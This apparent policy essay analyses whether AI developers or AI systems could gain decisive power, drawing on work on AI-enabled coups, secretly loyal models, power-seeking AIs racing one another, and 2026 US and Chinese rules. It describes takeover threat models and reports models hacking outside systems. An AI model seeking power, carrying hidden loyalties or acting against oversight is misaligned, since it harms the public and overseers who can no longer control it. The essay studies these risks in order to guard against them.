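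But it does illustrate Kokotajlo's main reply, that small groups often gain control of much larger bodies from within. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he imagined a company taking over the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. He usually also imagined that AI systems had already taken over the company.

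Christiano assumes that power follows economic size, so a company could not get far ahead without first becoming a large part of the world economy. Kokotajlo's reply depends on AI being so good at persuasion and political strategy that the people who run a state no longer want to act against the company, or no longer know that they should. Ordinary lobbying already has some effect. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers for early access to their models, after a delay in which the period for voluntary review shrank from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the change the industry's "latest victory". Such influence falls far short of controlling a government, and companies with opposing interests usually lobby against one another.

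Kokotajlo later became more interested in points of no return than in decisive advantages. A government that came to depend on a company's AI for defence, for instance, might lose the practical ability to restrain the company some time before the company could rule anyone. This might happen without anyone noticing.

### AI in place of soldiers and officials

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more detailed case that a small group could seize power. Today, even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy going. If AI could do those jobs, a leader would no longer have to worry that people might refuse.

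The leaders of a company or government could replace their staff with AI that obeys only them. Someone inside a developer could train its AI to be secretly loyal to one person, and that loyalty could spread as the AI helped build later models or was installed in military equipment. A group with exclusive access to the most advanced AI could also have the equivalent of millions of experts in hacking, strategy and weapons design, while everyone else had only older models.

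If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work during its crisis in 2023, the employees' threat to leave would have had little effect. The same would be true of a protest like the one at Google.

None of this requires a large market share. A developer with 90 percent of sales would gain little ability to seize power if its model were no better than its rivals'. A developer that had 20 percent of sales but kept a far stronger model for itself would be more dangerous, and market statistics would not reveal the danger.

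The argument depends on AI becoming reliable enough to replace people in most of the jobs that matter, and on its obeying the few people in charge. Armies still consist mostly of people, so replacing soldiers looks furthest off. But many coups have succeeded with a small force because the other soldiers stayed in their barracks. The argument also assumes that outsiders neither discover the plan nor get comparable AI in time. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major laboratories think Chinese spies have probably already got in. If they are right, sole access may not last, though a stolen model would strengthen another government and do little for the public.

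### When is a lead long enough to use?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple test of whether a lead is long enough to disable a rival. They wrote it for a contest between two AI systems that seek power for themselves, but it also helps with two companies. The leader succeeds if:

attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the rival. The lag is how far behind the rival is, and defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself once it reaches the same stage. If the lag is three months and defence time is one month, the rival will be protected after four months. An attack that takes two months will therefore succeed, but one that takes six will come too late.

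Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the attacker may well have the advantage. In hacking, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find only one weakness, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will work. If both have the resources to search thoroughly, the defender can find and repair nearly every weakness, and may then have the advantage.

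A lead of a few months could therefore be enough against another developer if attacks are quick. It would help much less against a major state, which already has armed forces, and in some cases nuclear weapons, and can respond without first developing its own AI. The model also leaves out human efforts to detect and shut down a dangerous AI, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider it an open question whether these efforts would work.

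### Decisive power without a monopoly

The argument about challengers concerns a single company, but several companies could hold decisive power together. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". A market split equally among five companies would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000, which the American authorities regard as highly concentrated, but the index does not measure whether companies compete or cooperate.

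Competition helps against this danger only while the companies have more to gain by opposing one another than by cooperating. A cartel is usually fragile because each member can profit by secretly breaking the agreement, and that temptation would be very strong if the reward were a lasting lead in AI. But two or three companies can watch one another much more easily than twenty can. OpenAI and Anthropic also share several investors and suppliers.

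Cooperation between developers can also have a good purpose. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together. They have asked because an agreement between competitors to hold back better products looks much like a cartel. The administration objects that the companies want protection from newcomers. Whether they would get it depends on the terms. If only the three leading developers slowed down, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would catch up. The leaders would gain protection if the rules also kept everyone else from training models as good as theirs.

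A company that joined forces with a government would no longer depend on its own sales. That dependence was the main obstacle in Christiano's account. The company would supply the AI, and the government would supply money, an army and legal authority. The government could also deny chips, licences and contracts to the company's competitors, so the number of competitors at the start would matter little. Opposition would have to come from courts, legislators, voters and other countries.

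Competition between suppliers could still help a government protect itself from a company. A defence ministry that buys from three developers can compare their systems and drop any it distrusts. But if one disloyal system could disable the whole network, each additional supplier would also add a risk of sabotage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend other safeguards, such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, letting outsiders test it for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable models.

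### Which rules bind developers now?

The American government's recent measures rely mostly on companies' consent. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials test new models for security risks before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In the June order, the government also requested early access to other developers' models.

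On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although they own a large share of the world's AI chips.

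The accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had since agreed, in December, to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Auditors could help officials notice a dangerous company, but someone would still have to act on the auditors' findings.

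China has proposed rules with more force. On 16 October its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but does not cover foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The licensing rules do not bind anyone until the ministry adopts a final list. Until then, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

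| Measure | What developers have to do | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| US early-access agreements and order, May and June 2026 | Let officials examine models before release | No, participation is voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors | No stated penalty |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Get a licence to export listed technologies | Registration already does, licensing not yet |
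| California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | Yes, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |

A fine of $1 million is trivial for OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September. The European fine could be much larger. But none of these rules limits how powerful a developer may become, and older powers to tax, prosecute and seize property matter more for limiting that power. The American government's reliance on consent shows that it has chosen not to use much force, but is little evidence of whether it could. Whether it could matters less if officials hold back until force would no longer work.

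Controls on a country's own developers can also help their foreign competitors. Chinese open-weight models limit what American companies can charge for everyday work. China's draft export rules would make open-source exports easier to license than other exports, so they would not necessarily weaken that competition. Stricter rules could weaken it by keeping new Chinese models from being released abroad.

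### Safety risks from racing and from concentration

More competition might prevent one company from gaining too much power, but it might also make AI more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek argue that developers under pressure from rivals may neglect safety research and release models before anyone understands the risks. They write that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to a reckless race because it would give society more time to prepare. Regulators could also monitor a few developers more easily than many.

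According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That fits the worry about racing, though executives can ignore warnings for other reasons.

Concentration has dangers of its own. A monopolist could use its profits to develop more powerful models faster, and its buying power to get chips and staff that rivals need. If the whole economy relied on one model, one fault could cause failures in many industries at once. Vipra and Korinek also expect more regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate them. A monopoly might therefore be hard to restrain even if it is easy to monitor. Heavy regulation can increase concentration further, because a large company can afford compliance costs that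 would ruin a small one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare one dominant AI with many in the case where AIs act for themselves. They suppose that each superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form alliances with some of the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many, although a long war among the AIs could kill human bystanders.

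Their reasoning works best with large numbers, but only three companies are at the AI frontier. Suppose each produces one AI with a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If those chances are independent, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one AI shares our values (1 − 0.9³), but only about a 3 percent chance that a majority do. Three AIs are better than one if a single friendly AI is enough to protect people, but worse if it takes a majority. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and train on one another's models. If all three companies made the same mistake, having three would give no extra protection.

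Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to newcomers while holding every leading developer to high safety standards. Common standards would reduce the advantage a company could gain by neglecting safety. If other measures failed, Vipra and Korinek would consider breaking companies up by function, as the American government did with AT&T.

One version of that remedy would bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would then have to give up either their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic or much of their main business. That would weaken the ties between the leading developers and their suppliers, but also deprive two of the three companies at the frontier of some of their richest backers.
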